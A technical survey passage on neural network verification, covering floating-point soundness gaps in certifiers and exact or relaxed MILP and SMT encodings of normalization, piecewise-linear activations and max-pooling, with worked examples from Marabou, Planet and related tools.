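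Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find counterexamples to robustness proofs from MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then took the allowed image that came closest to a wrong label and changed its pixels at random by tiny amounts until the real network misclassified it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of convolution. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a counterexample. A fast but less accurate implementation, the Winograd algorithm, accounted for 32 of the 82.

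The verifier CROWN, which computes linear bounds without splitting cases, merges a ReLU that is always active with the layers around it, much as folding merges batch normalization with a neighbouring layer. Jia and Rinard note that computing the merged weights is not the same floating-point calculation as running the layers one by one. They also built a network on which CROWN proved robustness, and they found counterexamples under all five implementations.

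Both experiments used extreme cases, either images at the edge of robustness or weights chosen to cause failures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested more ordinary conditions. Its certifier multiplies the size of the input change by an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and checks that the result is too small to change the label. The certifier's implementation is formally verified and uses exact arithmetic, but it also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, though only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes people normally test, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

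That changed when Murray altered the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer, which lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found an allowed image that the classifier labelled differently. The same change with 3,000,000 produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing images, and with 4,000,000 it produced 370 for a classifier of small colour photographs. All three counts may be too low, because the search could have missed some false certificates.

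Batch normalization makes it easy to hide such a change from a verifier. In the one-channel example, adding 1,000,000 to both the convolution's bias and the stored mean μ leaves the query unchanged, because the folded bias contains only their difference and is still −1.25. But the original network must now store convolution outputs near 1,000,000, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. If the first input value rises from 0 to 0.02 and the second stays at 0, the output should rise by 0.03, but rounding removes the change.

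For a network from a trusted source, the mismatch mostly matters near the boundary of a property. A proof over the real numbers gives much weaker protection against someone who can choose the weights. The 2026 verification competition handles borderline cases by specifying which software checks counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions also allowed a small tolerance in the input region, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting the same property. They acknowledge that the new rules make the result reproducible but still dependent on one implementation.

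Some tools include rounding in their bounds. Murray's certifier keeps the sensitivity bound for real arithmetic and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. It rejects every false certificate found in the study and takes milliseconds per image, but it covers only fully connected networks. Murray also ran GPUPoly, whose bounds allow for any order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, this allowance eliminated most of its certificates on most of the models. PyRAT finished third in the 2026 competition. Its developers claim that it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't make that claim for graphics cards.

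Another option is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised version of it. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small problems written in C, including 12 on batch normalization and 12 on layer normalization, with layers of 2 to 10 values. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

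### Normalization that depends on the input

Other normalization layers compute their statistics from the current input even after training, so they have no constant mean and variance to fold.

| Normalization | Values that share a mean and variance | Affine at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | one channel, across the training data | yes |
| Instance | one channel of one image | no |
| Group | several channels of one image | no |
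| Layer | all the values the layer receives for one input | no |
| Root-mean-square | as in layer normalization, but with no mean subtracted | no |

Group normalization is not a static affine layer, although Yvinec and colleagues list it among the static affine layers to which their results extend. If ε is 0, doubling all the values in a group doubles both their deviations from the mean and their standard deviation, so the output stays the same. An affine map has this property for every input only if its output is constant.

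Write z for the normalized values before the learned scale and shift. For d inputs, layer normalization adds these constraints to a query:

- cᵢ = xᵢ − (x₁ + … + x_d)/d
- r² = (c₁² + … + c_d²)/d + ε, with r > 0
- r·zᵢ = cᵢ
- yᵢ = γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ

The first and last lines are linear. The middle two multiply variables by each other, and no finite list of phases makes them linear. For two inputs, let h = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The variance is h², and the first normalized value is

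z₁ = h/√(h² + ε).

With ε = 0.01, z₁ is 0 at h = 0, about 0.71 at h = 0.1, 0.89 at h = 0.2 and 0.995 at h = 1. The slope changes continuously, so the graph has no straight pieces that a solver could treat as separate cases. Instance and group normalization lead to the same kind of constraints. Root-mean-square normalization does not subtract the mean, but it keeps the squares, the root and the division.

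Verifiers can still bound the outputs of these layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that the d normalized values add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d. If one value is z, the other d − 1 add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |z| ≤ √(d − 1). The bound also holds for positive ε, which only moves the normalized values closer to 0. Compared with the simpler bound √d, it lowers the limit from 1.41 to 1 when d = 2, but only from 27.71 to 27.69 when d = 768, a common size in language models.

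The bound is the same for every input, so it does not use the region in the query. If h lies between 0.1 and 0.2 in the two-value example, z₁ lies between about 0.71 and 0.89, but the bound gives −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic does use the region, but it treats the numerator and denominator as independent and gives 0.45 to 1.41. Intersecting the two intervals gives 0.45 to 1. Such bounds can prove a property, but a counterexample found with them may be spurious.

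Branch-and-bound verifiers can improve the bounds by splitting the range of h and bounding each part separately. In the 2026 competition report, α,β-CROWN's developers say that it supports transformers and can branch on general nonlinear functions. A search that splits ReLUs must end because each half of a ReLU is exactly linear, but a curve remains curved on every part, however short. If the property holds only barely or not at all, splitting alone may therefore never settle the query.

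Researchers also change networks to make them easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a replacement for layer normalization called Signed L1 BandNorm. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive and negative parts with two ReLUs, limits the total size of each, and recombines and recentres them before applying a learned scale and shift. This avoids the square root and the division by a standard deviation. It performed best among the trainable replacements the study tested from scratch, though the study no longer recommends it for large models. A model has to be trained with such a replacement, so a proof about that model does not apply to an existing one with layer normalization.

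The vision transformers in the 2026 competition's ViT benchmark use batch normalization, which a translator can fold or write as linear equations. They also use softmax, which contains exponentials and divisions, so the networks are not piecewise linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and concentrates on tighter linear bounds for self-attention layers.

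## Leaky ReLU, absolute value and other elementwise functions

An elementwise function computes each output from a single input, as the ReLU does. Many alternatives to the ReLU are also piecewise linear, so each unstable unit becomes one disjunction with one phase per linear piece. The functions differ in the number and slopes of their pieces, and some are discontinuous where two pieces meet.

### Leaky ReLU

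A ReLU whose input is always negative has slope 0 everywhere it operates, so training can no longer change its weights. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives this "dead neuron" problem as the reason for using the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope α between 0 and 1. It computes y = max(x, αx), or, as a disjunction,

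(x ≤ 0 and y = αx) or (x ≥ 0 and y = x).

If the bounds show that x never changes sign, the unit is stable and becomes one linear equation. Otherwise l < 0 < u, and a MILP needs one 0/1 variable a:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ αx
- y ≤ x − (1 − α)l(1 − a)
- y ≤ αx + (1 − α)u·a

Checking both values of a proves that this is exact. If a = 1, the upper bound that contains l becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x. Then y ≥ αx gives (1 − α)x ≥ 0, so x ≥ 0. The upper bound that contains u becomes x ≤ αx + (1 − α)u, which simplifies to x ≤ u and excludes nothing. If a = 0, the upper bound that contains u becomes y ≤ αx, so y = αx, and y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0. The other upper bound simplifies to x ≥ l. The solutions are therefore exactly the points on the graph between l and u.

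With α = 0.1, l = −2 and u = 3, the upper bounds are y ≤ x + 1.8(1 − a) and y ≤ 0.1x + 2.7a. For x = 2, a must be 1, which gives y = 2, because a = 0 would require both y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 0.2. For x = −1, a must be 0, which gives y = −0.1, because a = 1 would require both y ≥ −0.1 and y ≤ −1. Setting α = 0 reduces the four constraints to the ReLU encoding.

The proof relies on 1 − α being positive. Huchette and colleagues also list the parametric ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is trained and may end up above 1. In that case the function is min(x, αx), and all four inequalities must be reversed. If a translator keeps the original directions with α = 2 and the same bounds, a = 0 requires y to be at least x and at most x − 2, while a = 1 requires y to be at least 2x and at most 2x − 3. Neither case has a solution, so the solver would report every property as proved.

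Some verifiers apply the same split without building a query, by moving a set of possible values through the network one layer at a time. The exact method in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* divides the set at x = 0, leaves the nonnegative part unchanged and multiplies x by α in the negative part.

### Absolute value

Since |x| = max(x, −x), absolute value is the case α = −1. The proof above needs only α < 1, so the encoding is still exact:

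- y ≥ x
- y ≥ −x
- y ≤ x − 2l(1 − a)
- y ≤ −x + 2u·a

For l = −2 and u = 3, the input x = −1 allows only a = 0 and y = 1.

Unlike the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, absolute value can decrease as x increases, so a tool can't find its output interval by applying it only to the two ends of the input interval. For inputs between −2 and 3, that would give outputs between 2 and 3 and wrongly exclude every input with |x| < 2. When the input interval [l, u] contains 0, the correct output interval is [0, max(−l, u)], which is [0, 3] here.

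A tool that supports only ReLUs can still handle both functions, because

- max(x, αx) = αx + (1 − α)·ReLU(x)
- |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

Each rewriting uses one ReLU and one linear equation, so the number of cases and the linear relaxation stay the same, but interval arithmetic can give looser bounds. In the leaky ReLU formula, both terms increase with x, so the interval is still exact. In the formula for |x|, the terms 2·ReLU(x) and −x move in opposite directions when x is positive. If x lies between −4 and 4, the ReLU lies between 0 and 4, and interval arithmetic puts 2·ReLU(x) − x between −4 and 12 instead of between 0 and 4.

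Another identity, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), doubles the number of disjunctions. If x can have either sign, so can −x, and both ReLUs are unstable. They have four combinations of phases, but the two in which the ReLUs have the same phase are possible only at x = 0.

The toy network of Bunel and colleagues outputs −|p|. Interval arithmetic could not prove its property from the two ReLUs, but it can from a single absolute-value constraint. Since p is between −4 and 4, |p| is between 0 and 4, so the output is at least −4.

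How much work the second ReLU adds depends on the solver. If the solver splits on ReLU(x) and then updates its bounds, ReLU(−x) becomes stable immediately. If a MILP solver keeps the original constants −2 and 3, the relaxation still allows ReLU(−x) to be as large as 1.2 at x = 0, even after the solver makes ReLU(x) active. The solver may have to branch again to remove this false value.

### Equal numbers of phases, different relaxations

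An unstable ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute value has two phases, and its relaxation is a triangle whose upper side joins the two ends of the graph. For the leaky ReLU, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) gives the slope of this side as (u − αl)/(u − l). The corners are (l, αl), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the area is (1 − α)|l|u/2. This equals |l|u/2 for the ReLU (α = 0) and |l|u for absolute value (α = −1).

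| Function | Area for l = −2, u = 3 | Largest error at x = 0 | Output range once the solver has chosen x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.08 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Absolute value | 6 | 2.4 | 0 to 2 |

A smaller triangle gives tighter bounds on later layers, so fewer of their units are likely to need a split. But the area is only a rough guide, because the relaxation is exact at the ends of the interval. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example with two ReLUs whose inputs lie between −3/4 and 1/4. The upper sides of the triangles are enough to prove, without a case split, that the outputs add up to at most 1/2, since the sum is largest when both inputs are 1/4.

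Verifiers that use backward substitution keep only one lower line per unit, so their regions are larger. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* uses y ≥ αx for an unstable leaky ReLU. With the values in the table, this gives a region with an area of 6.75, compared with 2.7 when both lower lines are kept. Using y ≥ x instead would give 4.5.

The last column of the table shows another advantage of the ReLU. An inactive ReLU outputs 0, so it drops out of every later sum. Suppose a later value is t = 2y₁ + y₂. If the first unit is an inactive ReLU, then t = y₂. If it is a leaky ReLU, t = 0.2x₁ + y₂, and if it is an absolute value, t = −2x₁ + y₂. In both of these cases t still depends on x₁ and on everything that feeds into it, so the solver has more terms to substitute and more variation to bound. A leaky ReLU with a small α adds little variation,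 but an absolute value passes on the full size of its input in both phases.

Xu and colleagues' shortcut removes some 0/1 variables from the last hidden layer. It applies to all three functions because it requires only a unit's lower constraints, such as y ≥ x and y ≥ αx for a leaky ReLU.

### Clip and ReLU6

A clip function leaves its input unchanged between two limits and returns the nearer limit outside them. ReLU6 is the clip with limits 0 and 6, and the hard tanh in the table of Huchette and colleagues has limits −1 and 1. ReLU6 has three phases:

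The ReLU6 function y = min(max(x, 0), 6) translates into the piecewise-linear constraint (x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (0 ≤ x ≤ 6 and y = x) or (x ≥ 6 and y = 6).

Bounds on x often rule out some of a function's linear pieces. If x lies between −2 and 3, ReLU6 is an ordinary unstable ReLU, and if x lies between 1 and 5, it is y = x.

A translator can also write ReLU6(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6). If x can go below 0 and above 6, this gives two disjunctions of two phases each. One of the four combinations would need both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 6, so three remain, as in the direct form. But the relaxation is looser. For x between −2 and 8, it allows y = 6.4 at x = 6 and y = −0.4 at x = 0, although ReLU6 stays between 0 and 6. Adding the constraints 0 ≤ y ≤ 6 removes these values.

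### Sign and rounding

The sign function returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Definitions differ at 0, where the ONNX operator returns 0 and many binarized networks, whose weights and activations are −1 or 1, use 1. The threshold unit that Huchette and colleagues list returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

No MILP can express this choice exactly, because its constraints can't include a strict inequality such as x < 0. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, therefore encode the closure of the graph, which contains the values on both sides of each jump. For the sign function with l < 0 < u, the closure is

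- y = 2a − 1
- l(1 − a) ≤ x ≤ u·a.

At x = 0 this allows both y = −1 and y = 1. If the network's value at 0 is one of these two, the query only adds possible behaviours, so a proof remains valid but a counterexample may be false. If the network returns 0 there, the translator has to add a third phase, x = 0 and y = 0, or the query can miss a real counterexample.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette note that the jumps occur on a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen real input would almost never land on one. A solver may land on one much more often, because linear programming methods tend to return corner points. Suppose a pixel v lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes sign(v), with sign(0) = 1. The output is always 1, but the closure also allows −1 at v = 0. This input is common in images because black pixels have the value 0.

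In the hidden layers of a binarized network, the translation can avoid this problem. If the biases are integers, so is every input x to a sign unit, and x < 0 means x ≤ −1. The disjunction (x ≤ −1 and y = −1) or (x ≥ 0 and y = 1) is then exact. This doesn't work in a first layer that receives real-valued pixels.

Both phases of the sign function are constant, so choosing either one removes the unit's variable from later sums. However, the function's relaxation is loose and allows every value from −1 to 1 at x = 0.

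Rounding has one phase for each whole number it can return. For inputs between −2 and 3 there are six, and in the phase for k, x lies between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5 and y = k. A MILP can express all of them with one variable y that takes whole values and the constraints

x − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ x + 0.5.

The relaxation keeps y within 0.5 of x regardless of the number of phases, so y differs from the true rounded value by at most 1. At x = 0.4, for example, it allows y = 0.9, although the true value is 0. Halfway values raise the same problem as the jump in the sign function. ONNX rounds 2.5 to 2, the nearest even number, while other software may round it to 3, and the constraints allow both.

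Quantized networks, which compute with small whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, combine rounding with a clip. An 8-bit activation can have up to 256 phases. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work that used Marabou to verify such networks. The users had to write the Round and Clip constraints by hand through Marabou's Python interface because PyTorch could not export quantized networks to ONNX.

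With the same counts as for the ReLU, the functions compare as follows when the bounds rule out none of their phases:

| Operation, per output value | New variables | New linear equations | New disjunctions | Phases per disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU or absolute value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Either one, rewritten with one ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
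| Clip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU6 as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sign | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, or 3 if sign(0) = 0 |
| Rounding | 1 | 0 | 1 | one per possible result |

### Tighter encodings for functions with many pieces

The triangle relaxation bounds a unit's output using only its input x, without using how x depends on the previous layer. For example, let y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), with v₁ and v₂ between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives y ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/2. At v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, this allows y = 0.5, although the true value is 0. The tightest upper bounds in terms of v₁ and v₂ are y ≤ v₁ and y ≤ v₂, which allow only y = 0 at that point.

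Anh-Nguyen and Huchette generalise such constraints to staircase functions, in which every piece has slope 0 or the same slope s. Examples include the ReLU, clip, sign and rounding functions. The encoding has one 0/1 variable per piece. These variables are integers at every corner of the relaxation, so no encoding with the same variables has a tighter relaxation.

The disadvantage is that a ReLU with n nonzero weights can have as many as 2ⁿ inequalities. The solver therefore starts with a few. Each time it solves the relaxation, it searches for an inequality that the solution violates and adds it. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette show how to do this search in time proportional to n log n + max(k, n) for n inputs and k pieces. Earlier methods did the same for ReLU and max-pooling units.

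Anh-Nguyen and Huchette use staircase functions as building blocks for a method that covers any piecewise-linear activation, with or without jumps. It therefore covers absolute value and leaky ReLU with positive α, although neither is a staircase function (the leaky ReLU has slopes α and 1). They tested the method on quantized networks and report that it reduced exact verification time.

### Exact splits and proofs in Marabou 2.0

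The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and max constraints. According to Wu and colleagues, version 2.0 supports twelve types:

| Constraint | Exact case splits | Otherwise | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, max, general disjunction | yes | – | yes |
| Clip, rounding | yes | – | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh | no | relaxation, with refinement | no |
| Softmax, product of two variables | no | relaxation | no |

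Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so they have no finite list of phases. When Marabou finds a false counterexample, it can refine its relaxation of these two functions by adding linear constraints that exclude that counterexample. When Marabou passes a query to Gurobi, it can encode the piecewise-linear constraints exactly, but it only relaxes the four that are not piecewise-linear.

Marabou splits cases by changing variable bounds, which avoids adding equations during the search. For a ReLU, it introduces the difference d = y − x, which is never negative. The active phase is then d ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is y ≤ 0. A leaky ReLU needs two such differences, y − x and y − αx, because neither phase fixes y at 0. Wu and colleagues found that this technique cut the running time of Marabou's linear solver by more than 50%.

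A proof in Marabou is a tree that follows the case splits, with a contradiction at the end of each branch. In the toy network, z + r + s = 0. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, the bounds are z ≤ −5, r ≤ 4 and s ≤ 0, so the sum is at most −1 and can't be 0. A checker can confirm this by addition, but it also needs a rule for deriving s ≤ 0 from q ≤ 0, where q is the input of the ReLU that outputs s. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists eight such rules for the ReLU alone. Other functions need their own rules because their bounds depend on their inputs differently. An upper bound on |x|, for example, depends on both bounds of x.

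*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced these proofs and tested them on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Marabou proved the property in 113 of 180 queries and produced a proof tree for each. Its own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the 1.46 million leaves, and an independent SMT solver confirmed the rest. The proofs do not cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search, so an error there could go unnoticed.

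Later accounts of Marabou add no functions to the table. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the same version of Marabou that its developers entered in 2023. Isac (2026) still says in the July tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* that proof production does not work with parallel splitting.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, present a separate tool, built on Marabou, that removes this limitation. It also learns from contradictions and writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID supports only ReLU networks, although its developers call the extension to other piecewise-linear functions straightforward. Its proofs also leave out preprocessing.

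A user who needs a Marabou proof for a network with ReLU6 could replace each unit with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6) or write its three phases as a general disjunction. Marabou produces proofs for both ReLU and disjunction constraints. The proof would apply to the rewritten query, so the user would have to check the rewriting separately.

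## Max-pooling as a choice among its inputs

A max-pooling unit returns the largest value in its pooling window. It is piecewise linear, like the elementwise functions, but it chooses among several input variables, so a larger window gives it more phases. For inputs x₁ to x_k, the constraint y = max(x₁, …, x_k) is the disjunction

(y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ xⱼ for every j) or … or (y = x_k and x_k ≥ xⱼ for every j).

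In phase i the unit copies xᵢ, and the inequalities ensure that no other input is larger. Without these inequalities, y can equal any value in the window, even the smallest, and the query admits false counterexamples. Each unit adds one variable and one disjunction, which has four phases for a 2×2 window and nine for a 3×3 window. It adds no linear equations outside the phases.

The examples below use one window with these bounds:

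- x₁ between 0 and 5
- x₂ between 1 and 3
- x₃ between −2 and 0.5
- x₄ between 2 and 4

The output y is at least the largest lower bound, 2, and at most the largest upper bound, 5.

### Ties, padding and overlapping windows

If two inputs tie for the largest, both of their phases hold, and Ehlers lets the unit be in either one. The query stays exact because both phases give the same y, just as the two phases of a ReLU agree at 0.

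Ties are common when pooling follows a ReLU, because every inactive ReLU outputs 0. If all four ReLUs in a window are inactive, all four phases of the pooling unit hold, and a solver that splits on that unit first may have to rule out the same inputs four times. Breaking ties would need strict inequalities, which a linear program can't express. If nothing else uses the ReLU outputs, the translator can take the maximum first and then apply a single ReLU. This gives the same result, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two values, and leaves the query with one ReLU disjunction per window instead of four.

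PyTorch and ONNX treat a padded cell in max-pooling as minus infinity, so it can never be the largest. If a window at the border contains the inputs −3 and −1 and some padding, the correct output is −1, but a translator that pads with zeros, as for a convolution, gets 0. If the pooling follows a ReLU, the zeros don't change the result, but each one adds an unnecessary phase.

The translator should leave padded cells out of the disjunction. A 3×3 window in the corner of an image with one cell of padding then has four phases instead of nine. Representing minus infinity by a number such as −10⁹ is risky, because a MILP with one big-M constant for the whole window would need that constant to be at least 10⁹.

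When the stride is smaller than the window, windows overlap and the translator uses the same variable in several disjunctions, which rules out some combinations of phases. For example, one window might contain v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the next v₂, v₃ and v₄. Each window has three phases, so there are nine combinations. If v₂ is the largest in the first window, then v₂ ≥ v₃, so v₃ can be the largest in the second only if the two are equal. The same is true with v₂ and v₃ exchanged, so seven combinations remain, apart from ties. If the translator gave each window its own copy of v₂ and v₃ without setting the copies equal, the query would also allow the other two combinations and would no longer be exact.

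### Inputs that can never be the largest

In the example, x₃ is at most 0.5 while x₄ is at least 2, so x₃ can never be the largest. Tjeng and colleagues drop every input whose upper bound is no greater than the largest lower bound in the window. This leaves x₁, x₂ and x₄, so the unit has three phases. The constraint y ≥ x₃ is also redundant, because y ≥ x₄ implies it. If only one input remains, the unit is stable and reduces to a linear equation. For instance, if the region shrinks so that x₁ and x₂ are both at most 2, then y = x₄.

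Applied literally, the rule can remove every input. Suppose bounds show that all four ReLUs feeding a window are inactive, so each input is exactly 0. The largest lower bound and every upper bound are then 0, so every input meets the condition for removal. A disjunction with no phases has no solution, so the solver would report every property as proved. To prevent this, the translator has to keep one input or set y to the constant, here 0.

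Comparing bounds also misses some inputs that the translator could drop. If x₁ = v and x₄ = v + 1, with v between 0 and 5, then x₄ is always larger, but the intervals [0, 5] and [1, 6] overlap. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that accounts for this dependence. For each input, the test solves a linear program to find the greatest margin by which that input can exceed all the others. If that margin is not positive, the translator can drop the input. Solving these programs takes much longer than comparing bounds.

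The same reasoning shortens queries about classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues remove any label that they can prove never has the highest score, and give this as one reason their verifier could handle larger networks. Bunel and colleagues build an "or" into the network using layers that include max-pooling units, since "c₁ > 0 or c₂ > 0" is equivalent to max(c₁, c₂) > 0.

### Boolean variables in Planet

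Planet, the SMT solver that Ehlers introduced, combines a solver for Boolean formulas with one for linear programs. It creates one Boolean variable per input of each max-pooling unit. For the three remaining inputs in the example, call them p₁, p₂ and p₄, where p₁ means that the solver has chosen the phase y = x₁. The Boolean formula requires exactly one of them to be true:

- p₁ or p₂ or p₄
- not both p₁ and p₂
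- not both p₁ and p₄
- not both p₂ and p₄

This is a one-hot encoding. A window with 16 inputs needs one clause of the first kind and 120 of the second.

The linear program always contains y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂ and y ≥ x₄, along with an upper bound on y that holds in every phase. When the Boolean solver makes p₁ true, Planet adds y = x₁, which together with the inequalities forces x₁ to be the largest input. When the solver makes p₁ false, the linear program stays the same, because either of the other two inputs could still be the maximum. Planet may therefore need several two-way choices to fix the phase of one unit.

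Planet looks for phases that follow from earlier choices before it calls the linear programming solver. In an example from Ehlers, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling unit. The first outputs between 0 and 1.5, and the second between 0.1 and 2. Once Planet makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the second must be the larger. Planet can also work backwards: if later layers require y to be at least 4.5 in the running example, only x₁ can be that large. These steps only update bounds, so they take time proportional to the size of the network.

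When the chosen phases contradict each other, Planet looks for a smaller contradictory set among them. It allows the constraints of each chosen phase to be violated and minimises a weighted sum of the violations. It then makes the worst-violated phase strict again and repeats until the linear program has no solution. The strict phases cannot all hold together, so Planet learns a clause that excludes that combination. The clause omits the phases that played no part in the contradiction, so it also rules out many combinations that the solver has not yet tried.

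### Bound updates in Marabou

Marabou 2.0 treats max-pooling as it does the ReLU, introducing the differences between the output and the inputs in advance so that a case split only changes bounds. Wu and colleagues give the version for two inputs. With three, the query contains

- d₁ = y − x₁
- d₂ = y − x₂
- d₄ = y − x₄

and all three differences are at least 0. To choose the phase in which x₁ is the largest, Marabou lowers the upper bound of d₁ to 0. Since d₁ can't be negative, this gives y = x₁, and the other two differences keep x₂ and x₄ from being larger. To undo the choice, Marabou restores the old bound. In return, the linear program has one more variable and one more equation for each input from the start.

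Each phase also tightens the bounds of other variables in the window:

| Largest input | y | x₁ | x₂ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| x₂ | 2 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| x₄ | 2 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

The phase for x₂ changes the most. Because x₄ is never below 2, x₂ must be at least 2, and the other two inputs can be at most 3. A solver can pass these bounds back to the layers that compute the inputs, which may make ReLUs there stable.

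### One 0/1 variable per input

For a MILP solver, Tjeng and colleagues give each remaining input a variable aᵢ that may be only 0 or 1. The variables add up to 1, and for every i

- y ≥ xᵢ
- y ≤ xᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

The constant Mᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs minus the lower bound of xᵢ. In the example, the other inputs are at most 4 when i = 1, and x₁ is at least 0, so M₁ = 4. Similarly, M₂ = 5 − 1 = 4 and M₄ = 5 − 2 = 3. The upper bounds on y are therefore:

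- y ≤ x₁ + 4(1 − a₁)
- y ≤ x₂ + 4(1 − a₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + 3(1 − a₄)

If a₁ = 1, the first line gives y ≤ x₁. Since y is also at least as large as every input, y = x₁ and x₁ is the largest. Then a₂ and a₄ are 0, and their lines exclude no true value, because y = x₁ ≤ 5 while x₂ + 4 and x₄ + 3 are both at least 5. The other two cases work the same way, so the encoding is exact.

For x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 2.5, only a₁ = 1 satisfies the constraints. Setting a₄ = 1 would require y to be both at least 3 and at most 2.5. As with the ReLU, a constant that is too small excludes real inputs. For example, with M₂ = 3, the second line would cap y at 4 when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, although the true output is 5.

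In terms of Marabou's differences dᵢ, the upper bounds on y are dᵢ ≤ Mᵢ(1 − aᵢ), where the constant Mᵢ is the largest value of dᵢ that the input bounds allow. The ReLU is a special case with inputs x and 0. Its constants are −l and u, and the constraints become the ReLU encoding.

Bunel and colleagues use a slightly simpler formula, which subtracts each lower bound from the largest upper bound in the whole window and gives 5, 4 and 3 in the example. The resulting encoding is also exact, but the constant for x₁ is larger than necessary.

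### A binary code for the largest input

Kouvaros and Lomuscio reduce the number of 0/1 variables by numbering the inputs in binary. A window of k inputs needs log₂ k variables, rounded up, instead of k. For the three remaining inputs, let the variables b₁ and b₂ represent x₁ when both are 0, x₂ when only b₁ is 1, and x₄ when only b₂ is 1. The lower bounds on y stay the same, and the rest of the encoding is:

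- y ≤ x₁ + M(b₁ + b₂)
- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − b₁ + b₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(1 + b₁ − b₂)
- b₁ + b₂ ≤ 1

Each bracket counts the digits where the chosen code differs from that input's code. It is 0 for the chosen input and at least 1 for all others, so M = 4 is large enough. The last line excludes the code in which both variables are 1, which belongs to no input. Without this line, that code would turn off every upper bound, and y could be larger than all the inputs.

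Windows whose size is a power of 2 have no unused codes. A 3×3 window needs four binary variables, which have 16 codes, so the encoding has to exclude the seven unused ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio add one inequality to exclude each. They use the same method to choose a wrong label in the negated property, where four variables are enough for ten labels.

Their test network, a digit classifier, had 147 windows of size 2×2. The binary code halves the number of 0/1 variables for these windows from 588 to 294, but each window still has four phases because any of its four inputs can be the largest. Kouvaros and Lomuscio didn't run the same queries with one variable per input, so their results don't show whether the smaller encoding was faster.

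It might be slower because the relaxation allows b₁ and b₂ to both be 1/2. Every bracket then equals 1, which turns off all three upper bounds at once. With one variable per input, the equation a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 1 prevents this.

### Sharp and ideal formulations

Anderson and colleagues classify MILP encodings, which they call formulations, by how tight their relaxations are. A formulation is sharp if its relaxation allows only weighted averages of true input-output pairs. No relaxation made of linear constraints can be tighter, because if it contains two points, it also contains every point between them.

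A formulation is ideal if every corner of its relaxation gives each 0/1 variable the value 0 or 1, as in the staircase encoding of Anh-Nguyen and Huchette. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but not every sharp one is ideal. If a query contained only one max-pooling unit with an ideal formulation and bounds on its inputs, a solver that returns corners would find a valid phase without branching. Constraints from other layers create new corners, so a network built from ideal formulations isn't ideal as a whole. Anderson and colleagues still expect tighter formulations of similar size to make the complete query faster to solve.

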